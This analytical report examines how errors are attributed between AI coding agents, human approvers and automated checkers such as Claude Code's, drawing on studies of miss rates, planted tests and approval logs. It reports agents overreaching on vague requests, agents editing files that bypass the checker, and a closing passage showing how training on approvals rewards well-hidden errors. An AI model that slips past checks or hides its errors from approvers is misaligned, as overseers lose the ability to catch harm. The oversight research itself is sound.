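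This gap matters a great deal for approvals because an approval prompt flags every proposal it shows. Every error approved at a prompt therefore belongs in the flagged column, and the avoidable ones include every case where the agent talked a person out of a correct judgement.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, a physician reviewed every answer, so we can treat all 92 of the system's wrong answers as flagged. Qi and colleagues' rule would assign the physicians the 44 errors they made before seeing the advice. The 17 errors that the advice caused belong in the unclear cell. Of its 92 wrong answers, the system would be responsible for 17 under the formal definitions and possibly for none under the conclusion.

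For a reliability record, it makes more sense to count all 92 wrong answers against the system and all 61 misses against the physicians, and to mark 17 of the misses as caused by the advice. That mark is useful because the remedies differ. Better training might have helped with the 44 questions that the physicians couldn't answer alone, while the remedy for the 17 reversals is to change how or when the system presents its answer. If somebody has to pay for the 17, sharing the cost seems fairer than putting it all on one side, since the system gave bad advice and the physician knew enough to reject it.

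With agents, "the person alone" is also ambiguous. It could mean the user judging the same delete command without the agent's explanation, or the user cleaning up the branches by hand. A user who would have approved the bare command might never have typed it. The error would then be inevitable under the first reading but avoidable under the second, so an investigator has to choose a reading before sorting errors.

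### When the AI has shaped the person's judgement

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a deeper difficulty called contribution dissolution, in which an AI may influence a person's goals, criteria and choices so early that nobody can separate their contributions afterwards. For example, a person might write every sentence of a document after an AI suggested its main argument and the standards for judging it. Ye cites research suggesting that AI has limited influence on people's overall direction, but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which people don't always notice.

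Suppose a developer has worked with an agent for months and has adopted its habit of treating any branch as stale after 30 days without changes. The agent proposes deleting such a branch, and the developer approves. An experimenter could hide the agent's explanation and ask the developer to judge the command again, but the developer would still apply the 30-day rule. The mistaken approval would look like one the developer would have made alone, even though the rule came from the agent.

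For the same reason, the 15% error rate in the earlier calculation may include some of the agent's influence. If the agent's past advice had raised that rate from 5%, the share of errors due to the agent would be 90% instead of 70%. But a company would struggle to measure the original rate, because developers who have never used an agent may soon be hard to find and probably differ from those who have in other ways.

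Ye argues that better logs can't fully solve this. They may show where the AI influenced a decision, but not whether a person adopted the resulting judgment as their own or who should answer for it. For example, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who had broken its ban on language models, but the results gave little evidence of whether those reviewers could defend their reviews. Ye uses the term "unowned judgment" for a decision that nobody is prepared to stand behind.

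Ye's short position paper relies on two illustrative cases, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens. Its argument also weakens some comparisons more than others. Comparing "the same developer, on the same day, with and without this note" is still meaningful, and a randomised experiment can estimate the difference. But that difference is the effect of the note, and a company shouldn't present it as the effect of working with the agent.

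Ye suggests that institutions work out which decisions need a person who can explain them, defend them and correct them if they are wrong. Before a deletion, for instance, the company could have the approver state on the screen which branches will disappear and why nobody needs them. An investigator could then judge that explanation without having to imagine what the approver would have done without AI. However, approvers might paste in the agent's explanation, so the company would need to ask for something the agent hadn't already supplied.

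Counting every bad proposal against the agent avoids most of these problems because the grader doesn't have to guess what the person would have done. But the grader does have to know what the user asked for, and an agent can influence that too. If the agent suggested adding remote branches to the cleanup and the user agreed without much thought, a later proposal to delete them no longer exceeds the request. A grader who reads only the final request could then judge that proposal to be sound, so the grader also needs to see who first suggested including the remote branches.

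## Estimating each party's error rate from approval logs

Counting every bad proposal against an agent, caught or not, requires knowing which proposals were bad. An approval log doesn't contain that information, so an operator has to estimate it from other evidence. Keeping three records helps because each needs different data.

| Record | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Bad proposals as a share of all proposals | Grades for a sample of approved and refused proposals, and the total number of each |
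| Approver | Catch rate and rate of false rejections | The approver's decisions on proposals that someone else knows to be bad or sound |
| Pair | Approved errors as a share of all proposals | Grades for a sample of approved actions, plus errors that people find later |

The pair's error rate should equal *b*(1 − *c*), where *b* is the share of bad proposals and *c* is the catch rate. If 5% of proposals are bad and the approver catches 60% of them, the pair's error rate is 2%. An operator who measures all three rates separately can check them against each other. If the approver catches 60% of bad proposals in tests but 3% of graded cases turn out to be approved errors, the approver is catching only about 40% in real work, and the tests were probably easier.

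### Outcomes nobody sees

The main difficulty is the selective labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a small-loans company. When an officer had approved a loan that a program would have refused, the repayment data showed which was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved, there was no repayment data to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misstated their accuracy for all applicants.

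Refusals are a smaller problem for agents than for lenders, because approvers refuse so few proposals. With a 97% approval rate, only 30 of every 1,000 outcomes are missing because of a refusal. If people report harm from eight of the approved actions and miss no harmful ones, the number of bad proposals must be between 8 and 38. A reviewer could narrow that range in an afternoon by grading the 30 refusals.

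The 970 approvals are harder to assess. A lender learns about a default when payments stop, but nobody may ever notice that a branch was wrongly deleted, so an unnoticed error looks like a success. Asking users whether the work went well won't help much, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who had missed defects in code were usually confident about it.

Approvers also know things the log doesn't contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem for judges, who may see information beyond the recorded data. An approver who refuses a deletion may have just spoken to the colleague who owns the branch. An operator therefore can't assume that a refused command was as safe as an approved one with the same text.

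### Grading a random sample blind

The most direct method is to have someone grade a random sample of proposals without knowing what the approver decided or what happened afterwards. Hiding the outcome matters because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues, a good outcome isn't the same as a good decision. A proposal to delete a colleague's branches is still bad even if the colleague happens to have a copy.

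Refused proposals are rare, so it makes sense to sample them more heavily and correct for that afterwards. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and the approver refuses 500. Graders examine 200 of the refusals and find that 120 (60%) were bad, so the approver caught about 300 errors in total. They also examine 400 of the 9,500 approvals and find that 8 (2%) were bad, so the approver missed about 190. The agent's error rate is then about 4.9% (490 out of 10,000), the approver's catch rate is 61% (300 out of 490), and the pair's error rate is 1.9% (190 out of 10,000).

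Most of the uncertainty comes from those eight approvals. With 8 bad approvals in 400, the true share could plausibly be from 1.0% to 3.9%, which puts the catch rate between about 45% and 76%. Halving that range would take about 1,600 graded approvals. At five minutes each, grading would take about 133 hours instead of 33. Grading more deletions and outgoing messages than file reads would find more errors per hour, provided the operator weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

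*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), for example, used a program to estimate the share of developers' written security rules for Claude Code that the product's built-in controls could enforce, and got 16.6%. Two people then labelled 60 items from each of three groups without seeing the program's answers or each other's. Each item from the largest group stood for about 63 others, and each from the smallest for about 2.4. The human labels supported only about a third of the program's matches.

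Graders' mistakes can badly distort the estimate when errors are rare. If 2% of approved actions are bad and graders wrongly mark another 2% as bad, the measured rate is 4%, double the true rate. A second grader should therefore check every approval that the first one marks as bad. Graders can also miss what the approver missed, especially if they read the same summary from the agent. They need to see the original request, the exact command and the state of the files, and sometimes need to talk to whoever owns those files.

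### Planting bad proposals

An operator can avoid most of the grading by inserting proposals known to be bad, then grading only those of the agent's own proposals that the approver refused. If the approver refuses 24 of 40 inserted proposals, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the approver also correctly refused 30 of the agent's proposals, the agent probably made about 30/0.6 = 50 bad ones. With only 40 tests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the agent could have made anywhere from 40 to 67 bad proposals.

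Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. Officers who found more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through. But the officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images.

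The calculation fails if planted errors are easier or harder to spot than real ones. If the approver catches 60% of planted errors but only 45% of real ones, 30 catches would lead to an estimate of 50 bad proposals when there were actually about 67. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers judged that 34% of a sample of projected images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario. The share was 8% when the system had added the item to a bag and 65% when it had added the item to loose belongings in a tray. A planted deletion of a folder that the user has never mentioned might be just as conspicuous. The best test proposals are probably real errors from other users' sessions.

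Planting errors also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch errors more easily when errors are more common. Airports welcome this effect because it keeps officers alert. An operator who tests approvers this way for one month and then stops shouldn't expect the measured catch rate to last.

The time needed to measure one person's error rate depends on how many prompts that person sees. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing stronger officers from weaker ones took about 100 tests per officer for modest reliability and an average of 481 for high reliability. If 2.9% of prompts were planted, matching the airport's rate for images, someone who answers 400 prompts a day would reach 100 tests in about nine working days, while someone who answers 20 a day would need more than eight months. An operator can estimate a whole team's error rate much sooner than it can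 fairly compare the team's members.

Anthropic used planted commands to compare people with its automated checker. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so their catch rate is probably lower than that of developers protecting their own files.

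The study measured only how often approvers accepted bad proposals. A fair test also includes sound proposals that look suspicious, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same proposals separately can reveal how many errors they both missed. Suppose one correctly refuses 30 bad proposals and the other refuses 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's 30. If that reviewer catches half of all bad proposals, 25 catches imply 50 bad proposals in total:

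30 × 25 / 15 = 50.

Together they caught 40, so about 10 got past both. The first reviewer's catch rate is 15/25, or 60%, and the second's is 50%. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). It requires knowing which errors both reviewers found, not just how many each found.

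The formula works only if the errors one reviewer catches are no more likely than the rest to be caught by the second reviewer. If a misleading summary steers both reviewers towards the same 20 errors, the estimated total falls to 30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5. Two or three errors then seem to have got past both reviewers, when the true number may be 15.

Reviewers can overlap too much even if nothing misleads them, because some errors are easier to see. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy and 25 are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The formula then gives about 36 errors instead of 50. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that allow for differences in difficulty and skill, and uses this type of method to predict how many bugs remain while crowds test a program. Those versions need more reviewers. *Predicting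 Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four, which most companies won't want to pay for except on their riskiest actions.

Anthropic's tester study has a known total to check the formula against. People caught 143 of the dangerous commands, the checker caught 937, and 137 were caught by both, so the formula gives a total of 978. The real number was 1,053, so the estimate was 7% too low. The formula was much further off for commands that got past both the person and the checker, giving 35 when there were actually 110. Operators most want to know about these errors, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

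False rejections make the estimated number of errors too high. If one reviewer finds all 50 errors and another rejects 40 proposals, of which only 25 are bad, counting every rejection as a caught error gives an estimate of 50 × 40 / 25 = 80. Someone therefore has to check which rejections were correct before calculating the estimate.

### Having the approver decide before seeing the advice

An approver can judge a command before seeing the agent's explanation or a checker's "safe" label, then judge it again afterward. Comparing the two answers shows how many misses the explanation or label caused, as it did for the physicians in Chanda's study. This requires two decisions for every proposal. Committing to an answer first may also make people more careful, so the result may not apply to ordinary approval prompts.

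Hiding the explanation at random takes less of the approver's time. Suppose a company has a computer randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 proposals and hide the agent's explanation on those.

| | Approved | Approved errors | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note hidden | 930 | 20 | 910 |
| Note shown | 965 | 35 | 930 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of bad proposals, so the note led to 15 more approvals of bad proposals and 20 fewer refusals of sound ones. These differences can be calculated without grading the refusals, but the catch rates can't, because they depend on how many bad proposals each group contained. If each group contained 50, the note cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%. If each contained 100, it cut the rate from 80% to 65%.

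Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues developed this approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and tried it in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a computer's risk assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decisions matched the computer's recommendation in about 70% of cases where the judge didn't see it and 76% where the judge did, but seeing the recommendations didn't make the decisions detectably more accurate.

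The comparison is valid only if the note affects the outcome solely through the approver's decision. An approver who reads that a folder has no backup might make one before approving, which would reduce the harm without changing the "yes" in the log. Approvers may also use what they learn from notes when judging later commands without notes, which would make the notes seem less influential than they are. The operator still has to find the approved errors in both groups.

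### Replaying and reweighting refused actions

An operator can find out what a refused command would have done by running it on a copy of the files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that does this before each decision. It saves the state of a sealed test environment, runs the command there, and gives an automated approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the saved state.

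The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Without the report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A grader with the same kind of report should make far fewer mistakes than one who has only the command.

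Caper added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. Replaying commands later would take more storage, because the operator would have to keep a copy of the files as they were at the time. A test environment also can't show everything a command would do. Wu, Chen and colleagues cut off the network because the system can't undo a sent message. A program may also behave differently on a second run or if it detects the test. A replay can confirm that a command deletes a remote branch, but somebody still has to find out whether a colleague needed it.

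Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar actions that the approver allowed. Suppose an approver allows 25 of 100 deletion requests, and 5 of the 25 turn out to be bad. One in four requests was approved, so each approved request counts four times, which gives an estimate of 20 bad requests in 100. This takes almost no extra work, but it assumes that the approver chose among similar requests more or less at random. A competent approver refuses the worst ones, so the true number is probably higher.

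Weighting can't help with a type of action that the approver always refuses, because there are no approved examples to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of these gaps. For approvals, this would mean treating a command that every approver refuses as bad, which is reasonable unless they all share a mistaken habit.

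Differences between approvers can also reveal some of the missing outcomes. If a company assigns prompts at random to a strict approver and a lenient one, the lenient one's approvals show what happens in cases the strict one would have refused. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

Adding randomness solves the problem more cleanly. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how the payments company Stripe adds randomness to its fraud detection to evaluate its models correctly. If a company lets through a random one in 20 of the payments it would normally block, each one stands for 20 such payments, though some extra fraud gets through. Nobody should run refused deletions on real files, but an operator could replay a random sample of them.

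### Testing Anthropic's automated approver

Claude Code's automated checker has been tested this way more than any other approver described here. In Anthropic's original evaluation, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, which Anthropic reports as its false positive rate. With a sample that large, sampling error only gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The true false positive rate is lower if some of the roughly 40 blocked actions were actually dangerous.

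The miss rate is much less certain. The checker allowed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

That range covers only sampling error. The set also leaves out errors that everybody overlooked, because someone had refused or flagged all 52 actions. In the tester study, the checker missed 4% of the commands that the testers had refused and 12% of those they had approved, so its miss rate was about three times higher for errors that people overlooked. If the same ratio held in real sessions, and there were one unnoticed error for every noticed one, the overall miss rate would be about 35% instead of 17%. Nobody knows either number, and the testers' commands were unusually blatant, but the calculation shows why the 17% is probably too low.

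The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of error.

| Test | Bad actions | Share the checker missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% |
| Vague requests, only actions the checker reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |
| Vague requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", with other people's similar jobs close by, so that the agent could easily go too far. The checker also refused 19.8% of the sound actions. Anthropic gives deleting remote branches as an example of what the checker should block, but the checker let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions in the study's branch tasks.

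Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose borderline cases. Both sets of results also fit Anthropic's explanation of why the checker fails. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, which is an easy mistake when the request is vague.

A new version of the checker can change all of these figures. Before Anthropic made the checker the default, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented examples. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

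If an operator does know an automated approver's error rates, it can work backwards to the agent's. The share of proposals that the checker blocks, *r*, consists of caught errors and false rejections, so

*r* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*, and therefore *b* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*),

where *f* is the rate of false rejections. If the checker blocks 1% of proposals, catches 83% of bad ones and refuses 0.4% of sound ones, about 0.7% of the proposals are bad. But if the agent mostly gets vague requests and the checker catches only 19% of the errors, the same 1% means that about 3.2% are bad, even with no increase in false rejections. The operator needs error rates for its own kind of work, and a published average won't do.

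### Whose miss is it when the approver is a model?

When an automated checker approves a bad proposal, the proposal still counts against the agent. The checker's failure to catch it belongs in a separate record for that version of the checker. A version includes the checker's instructions and the information it receives.

Some apparent misses never reached the checker. Claude Code allowed edits to files inside the project without checking them, on the grounds that developers can review and undo such edits. In Ji and colleagues' tests, when the proper command wasn't available, agents often edited the project file that listed the items they were supposed to cancel or delete. Of the 115 unsafe actions that went through, 51 were unchecked edits, 49 of them in tasks about deleting old stored files, and the log recorded each one as "allowed". These edits should count against Anthropic's decision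 to exempt them and be left out of the checker's catch rate, since a better model could not have stopped them.

An approver can also miss a harmful action because it lacks information. Anthropic's checker saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This kept the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision, but the checker couldn't always tell where the agent had found the name of a job it was trying to cancel. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the same approver model a report of each command's effects, the share of their hidden-danger tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Most of the original failures are therefore attributable to the design of the approval step, as they would be if a human approver had seen only one line of text.

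In Ji and colleagues' tests, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic had said it used for the checker. Two copies of a model may misread a vague request in the same way, so treating them as independent reviewers would probably underestimate how many errors both miss. An operator could test for this by running another company's checker on the same proposals.

Users decide less than the word "approved" suggests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 automatic checking was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan. A user who never changed that setting hasn't approved any particular action, so the record should attribute the approval to the default and not count an error against the user. Claude Code does return control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Approvals after that point count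 in the user's record, but they come from sessions where the agent was already having trouble, so it would be unfair to compare them with ordinary approvals.

### What a log must hold

All of these methods depend on details that ordinary approval logs often omit.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact proposal, the user's request and the state of the affected files | Graders can judge it later, and an operator can replay it |
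| What the approver saw, including any warning or explanation | Separates a careless miss from one caused by the screen |
| Who or what approved: a person, a saved rule, an exemption, silence, or a particular version of a checker | Puts the miss in the right record |
| When the prompt appeared and when the answer came | Exposes approvals too fast for anyone to have read the prompt |
| Which files, changes or earlier steps the approver opened | Shows whether they looked at evidence that could reveal the error |
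| The text before and after any edit, and the reason for it | Separates a caught error from a change of taste |
| Later reversals, repairs and complaints, linked to the original proposal | Finds approved errors that looked like successes |
| Whether the proposal was a test, whether the operator hid any advice, and its chance of selection for grading | Keeps tests out of the agent's record and lets the operator weight the sample |

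*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the request is only a notification. An approval after that point shouldn't count as the approver's miss.

A fuller log may contain passwords and private messages, and it can become very large. Caper's reports show that a useful record can be small. Half of them were under about 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for a typical full trace. The reports also record the type of any password or key found in a command's output without copying it.

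Later corrections need a fixed deadline. If a company calculates October's and November's error rates on December 1, people have had a month longer to discover October's mistakes, so the agent will seem to be improving. Counting only errors discovered within 30 days of each action makes the months comparable. The company can list later discoveries separately, such as a deleted branch that nobody misses until January.

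## How counting rules change the behaviour they measure

Companies use error rates to decide how closely to check an agent. A manager who sees a low rate may assign fewer reviewers, show fewer approval prompts or let the agent act alone. Approvers then catch fewer errors, which changes next month's rate. Under some counting rules the rate falls, which seems to justify reducing oversight further.

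### When a low error rate leads to fewer checks

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals a month, 50 of them bad, and its approver catches 60% of the bad ones and never refuses a sound one. The company cuts review time whenever the agent's recorded error rate is below 3.2%. Each cut lowers the catch rate by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, then to about 34%, and so on, while the agent stays the same.

| What the company counts | Result | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 12 |
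|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Recorded error rate | 3.0% | 2.25% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| | Approved errors | 20 | 27.5 | 33 | 37 | 49 |
| Executed errors | Recorded error rate | 2.0% | 2.75% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| | Approved errors | 20 | 27.5 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| All bad proposals | Recorded error rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| | Approved errors | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

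If the company counts refusals, each cut to the checks lowers the recorded rate, which leads to the next cut. Over the year, about 484 bad proposals get through, compared with 240 if the company had left the checks unchanged. The company also loses its ability to notice a change in the agent. By month 6 the approver catches only 14% of bad proposals, so if an update doubled the number of bad proposals to 100 a month, the recorded rate would be 1.4%, less than half the starting rate.

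When only executed errors count, the agent's error rate rises as the checks weaken, and the cuts stop in month 3. The cuts never start if all bad proposals count, because the agent is over the limit from the beginning. Charging the approver with every approved error works as badly as counting refusals, since the agent's rate is always zero. Splitting each error equally between the agent and the approver works just as badly, because the agent's rate would be only 2.5% even if all 50 bad proposals ran, and the cuts would continue.

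The 3.2% limit is invented, and the results depend on it. With a limit of 6%, counting all bad proposals would also start the cuts, and nothing would stop them, because the rate of bad proposals doesn't change with the catch rate. But the harm couldn't exceed the company's limit, since an agent can't carry out more bad proposals than it makes, whereas counting refusals puts no such ceiling on the harm.

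Counting executed errors works less well when people overlook some of the harm. If they notice half of it, the recorded rate is 1.0% in month 1 and can never exceed 2.5%, so the cuts never stop. In this example, the cuts stop only if people notice more than 64% of approved errors.

Late discovery causes a milder problem. Suppose people notice every error two months after the action, and the company counts it in the month of discovery. The recorded rate stays at 2.0% through month 3 and passes the limit only in month 5. By then the approver catches 19% of bad proposals, and about 40 get through each month instead of 33. The rate keeps rising for two months after the cuts stop, which could easily lead a manager to blame the agent.

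Counting all bad proposals also requires finding the ones that reviewers approved. If people find only half of those, one busy month in which reviewers catch 20% of bad proposals is enough to bring the recorded rate below the limit and start the cuts. Each cut then lowers the recorded rate further, as it does when the company counts refusals.

### Systems that treat approvals as trust

Several proposed systems give an agent more freedom when people correct it less. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a framework in which an agent earns authority over one skill at a time. The agent can move up a level only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the company has an automatic quality scorer, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it, and a person must authorise the promotion.

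The requirement that corrections fall is meant to detect learning, but an agent can also meet it because its reviewer is getting tired. In the simulation, the refusal rate falls every month although the agent learns nothing. An equally good agent with a consistently careful reviewer would have a steady correction rate and could pass this test only by chance. The framework automatically demotes an agent when corrections become too frequent or its requests too unfamiliar, but a reviewer who has stopped checking won't make the corrections that would trigger the first kind of demotion.

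Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can come from a reviewer who no longer checks carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers and periodically testing them with planted cases. Their small pilot used a model to grade output quality, so it can't show whether the promotion rules promote the right agents.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends fewer human interventions as a system proves reliable, with a person approving and documenting each increase in autonomy. That approval is a safeguard if the person sees independent evidence of reliability, but it adds little if they see only a falling refusal rate.

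Other systems learn when to ask. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent seeks their input. They also describe a system that uses context and a user's earlier choices to predict whether the user will allow access to data. These systems could spare people many pointless prompts. But one of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. A system that learned from those three hours would treat the effect of a deadline as a lasting preference.

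### Charging people for errors

Counting rules also affect behaviour directly when people lose money, bonuses or standing over the errors in their records. Suppose checking a proposal takes an approver 1 unit of effort and prevents 1.5 units of expected harm, so the check is worth making. If the company penalises the approver for half of any harm, checking saves them only 0.75 units, so they are better off skipping it. If it penalises them for all of the harm, checking saves them 1.5 units and they do it.

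Raising the approver's share of the loss doesn't solve the problem if the agent's supplier faces a similar choice. Suppose each can spend 1 to prevent 1.5 of harm. Each will do so only if its share is more than 1/1.5, or two thirds. The two shares can't both exceed two thirds, so no division of the loss gives both parties a reason to act.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) concluded that to solve this free-rider problem, an outsider has to run an incentive scheme whose payments don't add up to the team's total output. For approvals, that could mean charging the supplier and the approver the full loss each. The company would then collect twice what it lost, but could return the extra as fixed payments that don't depend on errors.

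The problem arises because the outsider can't see who made an effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the usual assumption that only the team's output is observable, so pay can depend only on that. A company that tests its approvers with planted errors can also see how often they catch them, so it can reward a good catch rate without dividing up losses. Its reliability records also don't have to split each error into shares that add up to one, so they can still show the error in full for both the AI and the approver.

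Full charges are harder to defend when people pay them with real money. The 1.5 units of expected harm might be a 1% chance of losing 150, and few employees would accept that gamble for the sake of one click. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when people dislike risk. Among schemes whose payments add up to the total, a "massacre" contract produces the right effort in the widest range of cases. It punishes all but one member when the result is poor, and few approvers seem likely to sign one.

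An approver who fears blame can also easily avoid it by refusing proposals. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong deletion takes ten hours to repair, and refusing a sound one causes an hour of delay. The company loses an average of 0.2 hours if the approver says yes and 0.98 hours if they refuse, so they should say yes. But if the company blames them for harm and not for delay, they will refuse this deletion and every other proposal that carries any risk.

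Blaming approvers for the errors they let through is hardest on those who can't see what they are approving. Someone who sees only a one-line prompt has nothing more to check, so they can only refuse or accept blame for errors they couldn't have known about. Blaming them for false rejections as well would discourage blanket refusals, but they would then be blamed for mistakes in both directions. The company would do better to change the approval screen so that it shows what they need to check.

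### Does paying or warning people make them check?

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested what happens when people earn more for deciding by themselves. Their starting point is a model of a rational person who can accept an AI's answer for free or work out their own at a cost. The person should accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

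Suppose a right answer earns 4 points, a wrong answer loses 1, and thinking the problem through is equivalent to losing 0.5. A person who would be right 75% of the time should accept answers from an AI that is right only 65% of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap shrinks as the stakes rise and widens as the work gets harder.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they hadn't pressed "accept". A third earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a 6 pence bonus if they hadn't pressed "accept" and the AI's confidence was low.

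| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus improved judgement where it was most useful but slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives an estimated 15 or so correct per person in the targeted-bonus group, compared with about 16 in the group with no bonus. The acceptance figures give extra weight to participants who behaved consistently, so the average person may have changed less than the table suggests.

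The bonus on every photograph mostly changed which button people pressed. Participants in that group chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. An approver who gets credit for edits or refusals could do something similar by renaming a file before approving the command, which would make the review look careful in the log.

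Accountability can change behaviour without involving money. In flight simulations, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated battle. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80%, but holding students accountable removed the difference.

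*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on some professional pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may also feel responsible already, in which case imposed accountability would add little.

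Warning people that an AI system can make errors seems to improve their checking more than telling them they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who got only general information, but participants who were told that the decision was their responsibility did not. More thorough checking was associated with better choices of applicant.

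These results suggest that writing "you are responsible for this action" on an approval screen will achieve little. Holding people accountable for accuracy may help when they can find the error by checking more carefully, as they usually could in the simulators. None of these experiments followed people through months of mostly sound proposals, and the two that found a benefit used aids or tasks unlike a modern agent and its work. An aid that is wrong 20% or 40% of the time gives people constant reminders to check.

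### Training an agent on approvals

The agent's behaviour can also change if its developer uses approvals as a training signal. Suppose half of the 50 bad proposals have obvious errors and the approver catches 90% of them, while the other half have well-hidden errors and the approver catches 30%. The overall catch rate is still 60%. Training that rewards approvals and penalises refusals will strongly discourage the obvious errors, but it will reward the hidden ones more often than it penalises them, because the approver misses 70% of them.

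If the agent responds by making 5 obvious errors and 35 hidden ones, its bad proposals fall from 50 to 40 and refusals fall from 30 to 15. The agent has improved by a count of all bad proposals, but approved errors rise from 20 to 25, so more harm gets through. The approver's catch rate falls from 60% to 37.5%, even though the approver hasn't changed. A company that trains on approvals therefore needs to track the number of approved errors as well as the agent's own rate of bad proposals.

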